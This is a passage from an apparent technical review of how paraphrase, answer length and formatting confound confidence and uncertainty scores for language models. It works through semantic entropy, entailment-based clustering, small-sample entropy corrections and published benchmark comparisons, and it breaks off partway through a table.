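# Paraphrase, step count and formatting as confounds in confidence measures for language models

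## Confidence scores and the variation they should ignore

A confidence measure assigns a language model's output a number meant to track how likely the output is to be correct. An uncertainty score is the same thing with the sign reversed. Engineers use these numbers to decide when a system should decline to answer, when it should pass a question to a stronger model, and how much weight to give each of several answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) that confidence is harder to measure for language than for image classification, where a picture in one class is not also in another. A language model can give the same answer in many wordings and lengths, with more steps or fewer, as a paragraph or as a list. Differences that leave the answer unchanged are surface variation, and they change the scores that many confidence measures produce.

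### One question, six outputs

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave Google's language model PaLM-540B this word problem. Henry made two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far did he travel between the stops? The answer is 25 miles. Suppose a model answers the question six times.

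| Output | Text |
|---|---|
| A | 25 |
| B | Henry rode 25 miles between the stops. |
| C | The trip was 60 miles long. The second stop came at 60 − 15 = 45 miles. So Henry rode 45 − 20 = 25 miles between the stops. |
| D | Step 1: The trip is 60 miles long. Step 2: The first stop is at mile 20. Step 3: The second stop is 15 miles before the end. Step 4: 60 − 15 = 45, so the second stop is at mile 45. Step 5: The stretch between the stops runs from mile 20 to mile 45. Step 6: 45 − 20 = 25 miles. |
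| E | • First stop: mile 20 • Second stop: mile 45 • Distance between them: 25 miles |
| F | The trip was 60 miles long. The first stop came at 20 miles. So Henry rode 60 − 20 = 40 miles between the stops. |

A to E give the same answer in five forms. F is wrong, with the same mistake PaLM-540B made when it subtracted 20 from 60 and left out the last 15 miles.

A confidence score can be wrong if it counts differences in form as uncertainty. Five of the six outputs agree on 25, but a program that compares them character by character finds six different strings. Each string gets one sixth of the vote, so the model appears as uncertain as possible for six outputs.

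The opposite error is to assume that answers agree because they share a form. Every word and number in F except "first" and "40" also occurs in C, whereas C and A share only "25". A program that measures agreement by shared words will therefore place C closer to F, which is wrong, than to A, which gives the right answer with nothing else.

### Where the outputs come from, and how to compare them

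A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Kuhn and colleagues found that raising it made a model's answers more varied and less often correct.

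A reasoning trace is the written steps before a final answer. C, D and F have one, and A has none. Traces add a lot of surface variation, since a model can split, merge or reorder steps and still reach 25. They are also hard to compare. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that long traces lack clean step boundaries and that a second run can produce different intermediate steps.

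One of two standard tools for comparing texts by something other than their characters is the text embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained so that texts with related meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, and it equals 1 when the directions coincide. The comparison takes little compute, but a single number for a whole response can hide where two responses differ. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared traces that six models wrote for the same questions in seven languages, keeping only pairs in which both answers were correct. Of the pairs in the top quarter by whole-response cosine, between 52.1% and 67.3% fell outside the top quarter when the researchers matched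 the traces step by step. Two unrelated rankings would give 75%, so the whole-response cosine provided some information about the steps, but not much.

The other tool is an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts and labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. If each text follows from the other, they mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues attach the question to both texts before running the classifier, because a bare "25" has no clear meaning without the question.

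### Five ways to get a number

The oldest approach reads the model's own token probabilities. The probability of an output $s$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is the product

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. No factor exceeds one, so each extra token can only lower the product, which handicaps D against A whatever answer it contains. The usual repair takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) writes as

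$$\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\Big).$$

The choice between the raw product and the geometric mean of token probabilities can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and chose the final answer by a vote across the solutions. PaLM-540B got 59.9% of the problems right when votes were weighted by the raw product and 74.1% when they were weighted by the geometric mean, which corrects for length. An unweighted vote reached 74.4%, because the length-corrected probabilities were so close together that they hardly helped to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

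The geometric mean also does not correct for differences in wording. If a model could answer either "Henry rode 25 miles" or "He travelled 25 miles", it splits its probability between them, and each sentence scores lower than their shared answer should. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey of the field, token-level probability "conflates linguistic variation with genuine semantic uncertainty".

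One can instead give the model the question and the proposed answer and ask for the probability that the answer is correct. This verbalised confidence doesn't require token probabilities, so it works with models available only through a company's interface. The answer's length no longer enters the score by arithmetic, but the model still processes the answer's wording and layout before it produces the number. A variant, which *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) calls linguistic verbalisation, infers confidence from hedges such as "probably". This variant measures the wording itself, so removing all differences of phrasing would leave nothing to measure.

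Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed the model a proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false, instead of asking for a number. The score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True". Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, normalise it as $P(\text{True}) / (P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False}))$. The score comes from the probabilities of two short continuations, however long the answer is. Kadavath and colleagues got better judgements when they first showed the model several of its own sampled answers.

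Trained probes use the model's internal activations instead of its text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit on questions for which they already know whether the model answered correctly. Kadavath and colleagues' probe, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", predicts from the question alone whether the model will get it right. It therefore gives A to F the same score, so the differences of form in the table don't affect it, but it also can't distinguish C from F. Other probes take their input from the end of the answer and can in principle distinguish the two.

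The last family measures agreement among samples. Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, in which a program extracts the final answer from each sampled trace and discards the rest of the trace. The method returns the most frequent answer and uses its share of the samples as the confidence score, which is $5/6 \approx 0.83$ for the six outputs above. On GSM8K this share correlated strongly with accuracy. The method needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. For free text, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses semantic entropy, which measures the spread of the samples over meanings instead of strings.

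Agreement among samples shows what the model tends to write. Reading it as a degree of belief requires assuming that, at the chosen temperature, the share of samples that express an answer equals the probability the model assigns to that answer being correct. Matta and colleagues call this assumption sampling faithfulness and observe that work on self-consistency usually takes it for granted.

Some methods combine these families. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a hybrid that combines the model's own probability with agreement among samples. A hybrid can be sensitive to paraphrase, step count or formatting if either of its parts is.

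### Meaning classes, and variation on two sides

A meaning class is the set of all outputs to a question that count as saying the same thing, whatever their form. Kuhn and colleagues define these classes with a relation, "means the same as", that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, and therefore sorts the outputs into classes that do not overlap. For Henry's trip, outputs with the same final number belong to the same class, so A to E form one class and F belongs to another. Semantic stability is the degree to which repeated outputs to one question keep the same meaning, even when their form changes. It is high in this example, and it would be perfect if all six outputs gave 40.

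Another way to deal with paraphrase is to have the model choose from lettered options, although most uses of a language model don't come with them. Kadavath and colleagues got well-calibrated probabilities from multiple-choice questions by printing the options with letters and having the model answer with a letter. They would not have expected this without the printed options, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability of the same answer.

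So far only the output has varied, but the prompt can vary too, and Matta and colleagues state a separate requirement for each. Write $\hat{c}(x, y)$ for the score of output $y$ to prompt $x$. Invariance to the prompt means $\hat{c}(x, y) = \hat{c}(x', y)$ whenever $x$ and $x'$ ask the same thing. Invariance to the output means $\hat{c}(x, y) = \hat{c}(x, y')$ whenever $y$ and $y'$ belong to the same meaning class. A measure can satisfy one requirement and fail the other. For example, agreement among samples gives every member of a class the same score by construction, but rewording the prompt produces new samples, so the share in the largest class may change.

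Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, call a confidence score "robust" if it holds steady across prompts and "stable" if it does so across equivalent answers. Their "stability" therefore describes the score, unlike semantic stability, which describes the outputs.

### Calibration and AUROC

Researchers mostly test confidence measures against two standards. The first, calibration, is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) illustrate it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be right. To measure miscalibration, they sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size, to get the expected calibration error. If only 60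 of the 100 predictions were right, their bin would have a gap of 0.2.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a score ranks outputs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A score that only favours shorter texts would rank A, B and E in the table above F, the wrong output, and C and D below it. Three of the five correct outputs score higher than the wrong one, so this score gets an AUROC of 0.6 from length alone.

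Researchers studying free text often prefer AUROC because, as Kuhn and colleagues explain, testing whether an answer's probability is calibrated would require adding up the probabilities of every way of phrasing it, which nobody can do.

Neither calibration nor AUROC shows whether a score depends on the answer at all. Matta and colleagues point out that a measure that gives every question the model's overall accuracy as its score is perfectly calibrated, although it doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC exposes that flaw, but it can still be high when the score depends only on the question. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each, and scored every answer only by the difficulty of its question. The calibration error was 0.01 and the AUROC was 0.83. This measure looks good by both standards, yet it would give C and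 F identical scores.

### When form is a confound and when it is evidence

A confound is a feature that affects a score but isn't what the score is meant to measure. Length is the standard example, though whether it is a confound depends on the comparison.

Within a single meaning class, length can only be a confound. All members of a class are right or wrong together, so once the meaning of D is known, its length is no evidence of whether it is correct. If D scores lower than A, the difference is due to style.

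Solution length can be informative when comparing answers to different questions. A model may write longer solutions to harder problems, and models get more of the harder problems wrong. Someone who knows only that one solution took three lines and another took forty therefore has some reason to trust the shorter one more. That reason disappears if the model wrote forty lines because the prompt asked for every step. Length and layout are evidence about correctness only when they result from the problem's difficulty rather than from style or instructions.

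Most scores have to serve both comparisons at once, so correcting for length relies on an assumption that may not hold. Kuhn and colleagues interpret dividing by length as assuming that an output's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. They consider this approximately valid in some cases but not in others, such as TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose reference answers are a word or a short phrase. A long output there may well be a sign that the model is unsure, so dividing by length discards useful information along with the noise.

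To test whether length confounds a confidence score, researchers can rewrite an output at several lengths without changing its answer and see whether the score changes. To measure how much of the score's success depends on length, they can group outputs from many questions by length and compute the AUROC within each group. If it is much lower than the overall AUROC, then much of the score's ability to separate correct from incorrect answers came from length, and the score will perform worse where longer answers are no longer associated with harder questions.

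## Paraphrased answers and the probability of a meaning

Wording can confound a confidence score, as length can, and a made-up example isolates the effect. Someone asks a model for the capital of France ten times, with sampling on. The table shows two sets of ten answers the model might give. In the paraphrase set, nine answers name Paris in three wordings and one names Lyon. In the city set, all ten answers follow the same sentence template but between them name four different cities.

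| Samples | Paraphrase set | City set |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Paris. | The capital of France is Paris. |
| 3 | It is Paris. | The capital of France is Lyon. |
| 2 | The capital of France is Paris. | The capital of France is Marseille. |
| 1 | Lyon. | The capital of France is Nice. |

The model's answer is much less in doubt in the paraphrase set. To put a number on this, researchers usually take the entropy of the distribution over outputs. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

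$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

measured in nats. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when $K$ outcomes are equally likely.

If every distinct string counts as its own outcome, both sets have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and an entropy of 1.28 nats. Pooling the strings that mean the same gives the paraphrase set shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers its entropy to 0.33 nats. The city set stays at 1.28 nats because no two of its strings share a meaning.

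The missing 0.95 nats are uncertainty about wording. Entropy over strings splits exactly into two terms:

$$H(\text{strings}) = H(\text{meanings}) + \sum_c p(c)\, H(\text{strings} \mid c).$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about how to phrase an answer given its meaning $c$. It can't be negative, so string entropy is never lower than meaning entropy, and in the paraphrase set it makes up three quarters of string entropy. If this term were the same for every question, it would not affect AUROC, which depends only on how the score ranks outputs. But some questions leave more room for rephrasing than others. The model will look more certain when it answers with a bare year than when it answers with a full sentence, even if it is equally sure of both answers.

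Lexical similarity, an older measure of agreement among samples, does worse than string entropy on this example. It averages the word overlap over all pairs of samples. Rouge-L, a common measure of overlap, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides twice its length by the total number of words in both texts. "Paris." and "The capital of France is Paris." share one word out of a total of seven, so they score 0.29. "The capital of France is Paris." and "The capital of France is Lyon." share five words out of twelve, so they score 0.83.

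| Measure | Paraphrase set | City set |
|---|---|---|
| String entropy (high means doubt) | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Meaning entropy (high means doubt) | 0.33 | 1.28 |
| Average Rouge-L (high means agreement) | 0.47 | 0.87 |

String entropy fails to separate the two sets, and word overlap ranks them the wrong way round.

### How to compute semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which they compute in four steps.

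1. Draw $M$ outputs $s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(M)}$ to the same prompt $x$, and record their token probabilities if the model's interface provides them.
2. Group the outputs by meaning. The first output starts a class. An entailment model then compares each later output with one member of every existing class. If each text follows from the other, the output joins that class, and if it matches no class it starts a new one.
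3. Add up the probability within each class: $p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$.
4. Take the entropy over classes: $SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$.

Grouping ten outputs can take up to 45 comparisons. The paraphrase set needs only nine if a Paris answer comes first, because each output is compared with just one member of a class. This shortcut assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive, which is only approximately true of an actual entailment model's judgments.

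Step 3 puts back together the probability that rewording splits. The full sum over phrasings is out of reach, so in practice the probabilities have to come from the samples. Farquhar and colleagues use two estimators. If token probabilities are available, let $\tilde p(s \mid x)$ be the length-corrected probability of an output (the geometric mean of its token probabilities). The estimated share of class $C_i$ is then

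$$\hat P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s^{(j)} \in C_i} \tilde p(s^{(j)} \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \tilde p(s^{(j)} \mid x)}.$$

The division makes the shares add up to one, which length-corrected probabilities don't do on their own. If only the text is available, the discrete estimate is the fraction of samples in each cluster, $\hat P(C_i) = |C_i| / M$. In both cases the estimate of semantic entropy is $-\sum_i \hat P(C_i) \ln \hat P(C_i)$.

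Suppose each Paris answer in the paraphrase set has a length-corrected probability of 0.6 and the Lyon answer has 0.3. The estimated shares become 0.95 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.21 instead of the 0.33 that counting gives. The entropy is lower because weighting by token probability reduces the influence of an unlikely answer that happened to be sampled.

On real outputs the two estimators differ less than this. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the class shares from the two estimators for five models on four question sets. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes, averaged at most 0.053 for any combination of model and question set. Counting therefore loses little when only the text is available.

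In their 2023 paper, Kuhn and colleagues used a different estimator, $-\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_i \ln p(C_i \mid x)$, where $|C|$ is the number of classes. They call it unbiased, which would be right if it averaged over samples. As printed, it averages over classes, so the single Lyon answer counts as much as all nine Paris answers together. With class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives 1.20 nats instead of 0.33. For the city set it gives 1.51, so the two sets stay in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.95 to 0.30. Farquhar and colleagues write in a companion post that weighting by class probability gave much better results.

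Semantic entropy gives one number per question, so the model's answer would have the same entropy of 0.33 whether it was "Paris" or "Lyon". To score a particular answer, one can use the probability of its class, which is 0.9 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "Lyon". Most experiments on semantic entropy instead generate one main answer separately, with little or no randomness, and test whether the entropy of the other samples predicts whether it is right.

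### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from Meta, in four sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, which the models had to answer from memory, and about 8,000 conversational questions from CoQA, each about a paragraph the models could read. An answer counted as correct if its Rouge-L overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3. They compared the method with string entropy (with and without length correction), lexical similarity and P(True).

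With ten samples per question, the 30-billion-parameter model gave these AUROC values:

| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| String entropy, length-corrected | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Semantic entropy also beat lexical similarity, uncorrected string entropy and P(True) at this size. Simply counting distinct meanings did surprisingly well on TriviaQA, where the ten samples contained an average of 3.89 meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

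Semantic entropy's lead over length-corrected string entropy was small and depended on the set-up. As expected, the lead almost disappeared on CoQA (0.675 against 0.673) when the researchers accepted only exact matches with the reference, because an exact-match grader marks correct paraphrases as wrong, and a score that ignores paraphrase cannot predict when that will happen. Semantic entropy did best at a temperature of 0.5. At high temperatures on CoQA it fell behind length-corrected string entropy, because many outputs were jumbled words that the entailment model could not sort.

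Farquhar and colleagues published a broader test in *Nature* in 2024. They targeted what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random seed would have produced a different one. They tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five question sets covering trivia, Wikipedia, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. The models answered in full sentences, without supporting passages. GPT-3.5 judged entailment between samples, and GPT-4 judged whether each main answer matched the reference.

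Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790. String entropy with length correction reached 0.691, P(True) 0.698, and a probe trained on the model's final hidden state 0.687. One test question asked which construction sector includes refineries and power plants. LLaMA 2 answered in several long, differently worded sentences that all named the industrial sector. String entropy flagged the answer as a confabulation, but semantic entropy did not.

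The gap to string entropy had grown from less than 0.03 to about 0.10. Longer answers are a plausible cause, since a sentence can be reworded in more ways than a name. But the growth can't be attributed to longer answers alone, because the researchers had also changed the models, the estimator and the grading, and had fixed tokenizer bugs that had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

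Measuring semantic entropy on paragraphs takes an extra step, because a model that writes the same biography twice may start with the person's family in one version and their profession in the other. Comparing the two sentence by sentence would then show disagreement where only the order of the facts differs. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a language model split each biography into single claims and, for each claim, write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4, which had written the biographies, then answered each question three times. The score for a claim was the average semantic entropy over its questions, with the original claim included among the answers. The test set had 150 claims about 21 people, and 45 of the claims were false. On this set, discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both an adapted version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely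 to be true.

### What later comparisons found

Later studies have been less favourable to semantic entropy. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, used the same five question sets but asked six models to answer as briefly as possible. Depending on the model, average AUROC was 0.78 to 0.82 for semantic entropy, 0.73 to 0.79 for length-corrected string entropy and 0.75 to 0.80 for lexical similarity. On Llama-3.1-8B all three scored 0.79.

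The smaller lead over string entropy fits the idea that short answers have little variation in wording to remove. Short answers also explain why lexical similarity does well. Word overlap fails on the city set because answers naming different cities share a sentence frame. When the answers are just "Paris" and "Lyon", they share no words.

Even in full sentences, wording and meaning often vary together. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 for the function of a protein called stard10, each sample described a different biological process in different words, so low word overlap would also have indicated uncertainty. Sets of answers like the city set can occur, but models may not produce them often enough to make lexical similarity perform badly on a benchmark.

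Lexical similarity outperformed semantic entropy on longer outputs. Nguyen and colleagues had Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, summarise documents, write email subject lines and translate sentences. They measured how well each score identified bad outputs to reject, on a scale from 0 for random rejection to 1 for perfect rejection. On the summaries and subject lines, lexical similarity got 0.23 and semantic entropy 0.14 when the outputs were graded with Rouge-L. Rouge-L also measures word overlap, which could favour lexical similarity, but lexical similarity still led when the researchers graded with BERTScore, which compares word embeddings (0.58 against 0.36). The differences were smaller for translation, at 0.61 against 0.57 and 0.73 against 0.70.

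The cause is the grouping step. Two long outputs rarely entail each other in both directions, because each usually includes details the other lacks. On one question set, the number of classes had a rank correlation of 0.83 with average output length. When each of ten samples is in its own class, discrete semantic entropy equals $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ for every question, so it can't rank the questions, while word overlap still varies between them.

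McCabe and colleagues compared eleven scores on five models with up to 12 billion parameters, and found that plain string entropy beat semantic entropy. They ranked the scores by how often each had a higher AUROC than the others. The 95% intervals for the ranks put string entropy third or fourth and semantic entropy, with or without token probabilities, between seventh and eleventh. The models answered in brief but complete sentences, as they had in 2024 when semantic entropy led by 0.10, so the earlier advantage doesn't carry over to every choice of models and questions.

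The widest recent test, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), applied 46 scores to three open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on four tasks: short factual answers, long factual answers, faithfulness to a supplied text, and refusal to answer questions about things that do not exist. No score was reliable on all four tasks. For a given model, the rankings of the scores hardly agreed from one task to another (a Kendall correlation of 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means identical order).

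The raw sequence probability of the response was among the seven scores with the highest average AUROC, while semantic entropy was not, even though sequence probability ignores paraphrase. One likely reason is that sequence probability scores the response being tested, whereas semantic entropy scores the question. Meaning was still useful in CocoaMSP, which adjusts the sequence probability by how much the samples differ in meaning. Agnimo and colleagues found that CocoaMSP was one of the two scores that best combined high and steady performance.

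These results show that wording is only one of several things that separate good scores from bad ones, and that on many benchmarks removing its effect helps less than one would expect from the 2024 figures. They don't overturn the argument from the paraphrase set.

### Meanings that the samples miss

Semantic entropy needs several samples for each question. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer, and they consider about five samples plenty. But small samples introduce error, because a meaning that never comes up adds nothing to the estimated entropy.

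The paraphrase set shows how large the error can be. Suppose the model's true probabilities are 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for Lyon, so the true entropy is 0.33. The chance that ten samples contain no Lyon is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, and the discrete estimate is then zero. The estimate averages 0.27 over all possible draws of ten. With five samples, Lyon is missing 59% of the time.

The error grows with the number of possible meanings. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) describes a simulation with 1,000 possible outcomes, of which only 141 appeared in the sample. The other 859 had a combined probability of 0.0467. Spread evenly over those outcomes, this probability would contribute 0.46 nats, about a tenth of the true entropy of 4.37, because $-p \ln p$ rises steeply as $p$ moves away from zero.

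Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they catch. They typically use the Good-Turing estimate, which is based on the number of classes seen exactly once, $f_1$. If many classes appear only once, the next sample will probably bring a new one. *SENECA* (2026), a paper on entropy estimation from small samples, gives the estimated total probability of all unseen classes as $f_1 / n$ for $n$ samples. The estimated coverage, which is the total probability of the classes already seen, is therefore $\hat C = 1 - f_1/n$. In the paraphrase set, only Lyon appears exactly once, so the estimated coverage is 0.9.

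The Chao-Shen estimator puts this coverage into the entropy formula. With $\hat p_i$ for the share of class $i$ in the sample and $k$ for the number of classes seen, it is

$$\hat H_{CS} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \ln(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat C \hat p_i)^n}.$$

The factor $\hat C$ shrinks every observed share to reserve probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the probability that a class of that size appears in the sample at least once, so rare classes get extra weight to account for similar classes that the sample missed. For the paraphrase set, the estimate rises from 0.33 to 0.53.

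That is too high if Paris and Lyon are the only two meanings. The Chao-Shen estimate averages 0.35 over all possible draws from those two, which is closer to the true 0.33 than the 0.27 from counting. But individual estimates vary more, so the mean squared error rises from 0.049 to 0.068. The correction suits questions with many possible answers better than questions with two.

McCabe and colleagues use "semantic alphabet size" for the total number of meanings a model could give in answer to a question. They estimate it by dividing the number of observed meanings by the Good-Turing coverage, $k / \hat C = kn/(n - f_1)$, which gives 2.2 for the paraphrase set. This treats the observed meanings' share of the probability as if it were their share of the number of meanings, and the two can differ greatly. In the simulation with 1,000 outcomes, the 141 observed ones held 95% of the probability,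 so dividing 141 by the true coverage gives 148 rather than 1,000. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how many rare meanings exist.

The formula also breaks down when all $n$ samples differ in meaning, because the denominator is then zero. For that case the researchers fall back on a second estimate, $U_{EigV}$, which treats the samples as points in a network and weights each link by the entailment model's probability that the two texts follow from each other. From the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that records how tightly the points hang together, they compute

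$$U_{EigV} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_i).$$

Ten samples that fully entail one another give 1, ten unrelated samples give 10, and partial overlap gives values in between. The hybrid estimate is the larger of the Good-Turing and network values, or the network value alone if every sample is different. To correct the entropy, McCabe and colleagues divide $k$ by the hybrid estimate and use the result as the coverage in the Chao-Shen formula.

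They tested the correction by comparing estimates from ten samples with semantic entropy computed from 100. The hybrid version had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3.1-8B the errors were:

| Question set | Counting | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
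| BioASQ | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.80 |

The reference value isn't the true entropy, since 100 samples can also miss rare meanings, but it is much closer than an estimate from ten samples. On three POTATO questions with Gemma-3-12B, the correction gave estimates at least ten times too high. In each case, the 100 samples contained only two meanings, and the very rare one happened to appear among the first ten. The same problem arose in a milder form in the Paris and Lyon calculation.

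Even a better estimate of semantic entropy can't distinguish mistakes from varied correct answers. McCabe and colleagues built POTATO from 131 questions with several correct answers, such as a request to name a continent. A model that names a different continent each time has high semantic entropy but makes no mistakes.

More accurate entropy estimates brought mixed gains in detecting wrong answers. Entropy with the hybrid correction ranked fourth or fifth of the eleven scores, above ordinary semantic entropy. The hybrid alphabet size ranked between first and fourth, and $U_{EigV}$ was the only score to rank between first and third. The Good-Turing alphabet size and the Chao-Shen entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh, as did the uncorrected estimates.

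So allowing for unseen meanings did not by itself help to find errors. The scores that moved up all use the network estimate, which probably helps because it separates questions that counting leaves tied. When all ten samples fall into one class, counting gives an entropy of zero, and the Good-Turing correction changes nothing because no class appears exactly once. The entailment probabilities can still differ between two such questions. They may be close to one for the first and barely high enough to put the samples in the same class for the second.

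## Deciding when two outputs mean the same

Semantic entropy removes the effect of paraphrase by grouping samples that mean the same, so grouping mistakes can change the score. The paraphrase set has nine Paris answers and one Lyon answer, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats when they are grouped correctly. If the grouping separates the two full-sentence answers from the shorter Paris answers, the shares become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the entropy rises to 0.80. If it instead puts "Lyon." with the Paris answers, the entropy falls to zero.

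McCabe and colleagues point out that missed matches push the estimate up, whereas small samples push it down by leaving out rare meanings. These errors can offset each other, which can make missed matches hard to notice.

### Three tests and four hard cases

In two-way entailment, the test that Kuhn and colleagues use, each answer must follow from the other once the question is attached to both.

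A language model can also judge whether two outputs mean the same. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 one pair at a time. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead lists all the answers in one prompt and has the model assign each a group number. A language model can also handle text that differs from an entailment classifier's training data. In *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) switched from a classifier to Mistral-Nemo for this reason when they had to compare incomplete sentences.

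The test that needs the least compute is an embedding threshold, which counts two answers as the same if their cosine similarity reaches a chosen value. Comparing ten answers this way takes ten runs of the embedding model, while an entailment classifier takes up to 90 runs, two for each of the 45 pairs.

The table shows what to expect from each test on four difficult pairs.

| Question | Pair of answers | Two-way entailment | Model as judge | Embedding threshold |
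|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did people first land on the Moon? | "1969" / "July 1969" | Different | Depends on the instructions | Depends on the threshold |
| What do mammals have in common? | "Mammals are warm-blooded and have hair or fur." / "All mammals (like humans and dogs) are warm-blooded creatures with hair." | Different | Depends on the instructions | Probably the same |
| Is the drug safe for children? | "The drug is safe for children." / "The drug is not safe for children." | Different | Different | Possibly the same |
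| What is the capital of France? | "Paris." / "The capital of France is Paris." | Same, if the question is attached | Same | Depends on the threshold |

"July 1969" implies "1969", but the year doesn't imply the month, so strict entailment separates them. Separating them makes sense if the user wants a date, but not if they only want the year. Researchers who use a judge can choose how much detail counts. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, uses a prompt that groups answers if they name the same drug or drug class. Ibuprofen and naproxen belong to the same class, so they could share a group even when the question is which of the two to prescribe. The paper calls such grouping "inherently underdetermined" because there can be more than one valid way to divide the answers.

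The mammal pair comes from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024). The entailment classifier rejected it, although the embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.927. The classifier also rejected two answers about mitochondria (0.974) and two about heating ice (0.893). All three pairs agree in substance, so these examples show that entailment can be too strict. They don't show that the embedding threshold is better, because there is no conflicting pair for comparison.

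Negation is an obvious problem for embeddings. The two sentences about the drug differ by one word and share a topic, so their embeddings are likely to be close. An entailment classifier, by contrast, has a separate label for contradiction.

Whether the Paris pair means the same thing depends on the question, because "Paris." alone isn't a statement. Attaching the question matters less when the answers are full sentences that repeat most of it. McCabe and colleagues asked for full sentences in their main experiments, and without attaching the question they still got results about as good as those of a language model judge.

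### How often the tests are wrong

Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment test against 300 hand-labelled outputs and found it right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. Errors can add up because grouping takes many comparisons, at least nine for the paraphrase set. If each comparison had an independent 7.3% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be 49%.

McCabe and colleagues compared all three tests with a human's grouping of answers to the questions in POTATO, each of which has several correct answers. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For every pair of answers, they checked whether the test matched the human's decision to put the two in the same group or in different groups. The table separates questions where the human found several meanings among the answers from those where the human found only one. The embedding method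 links answers within a chosen cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity).

| Test | Agreement, several meanings | Agreement, one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 0.85 | 0.89 |
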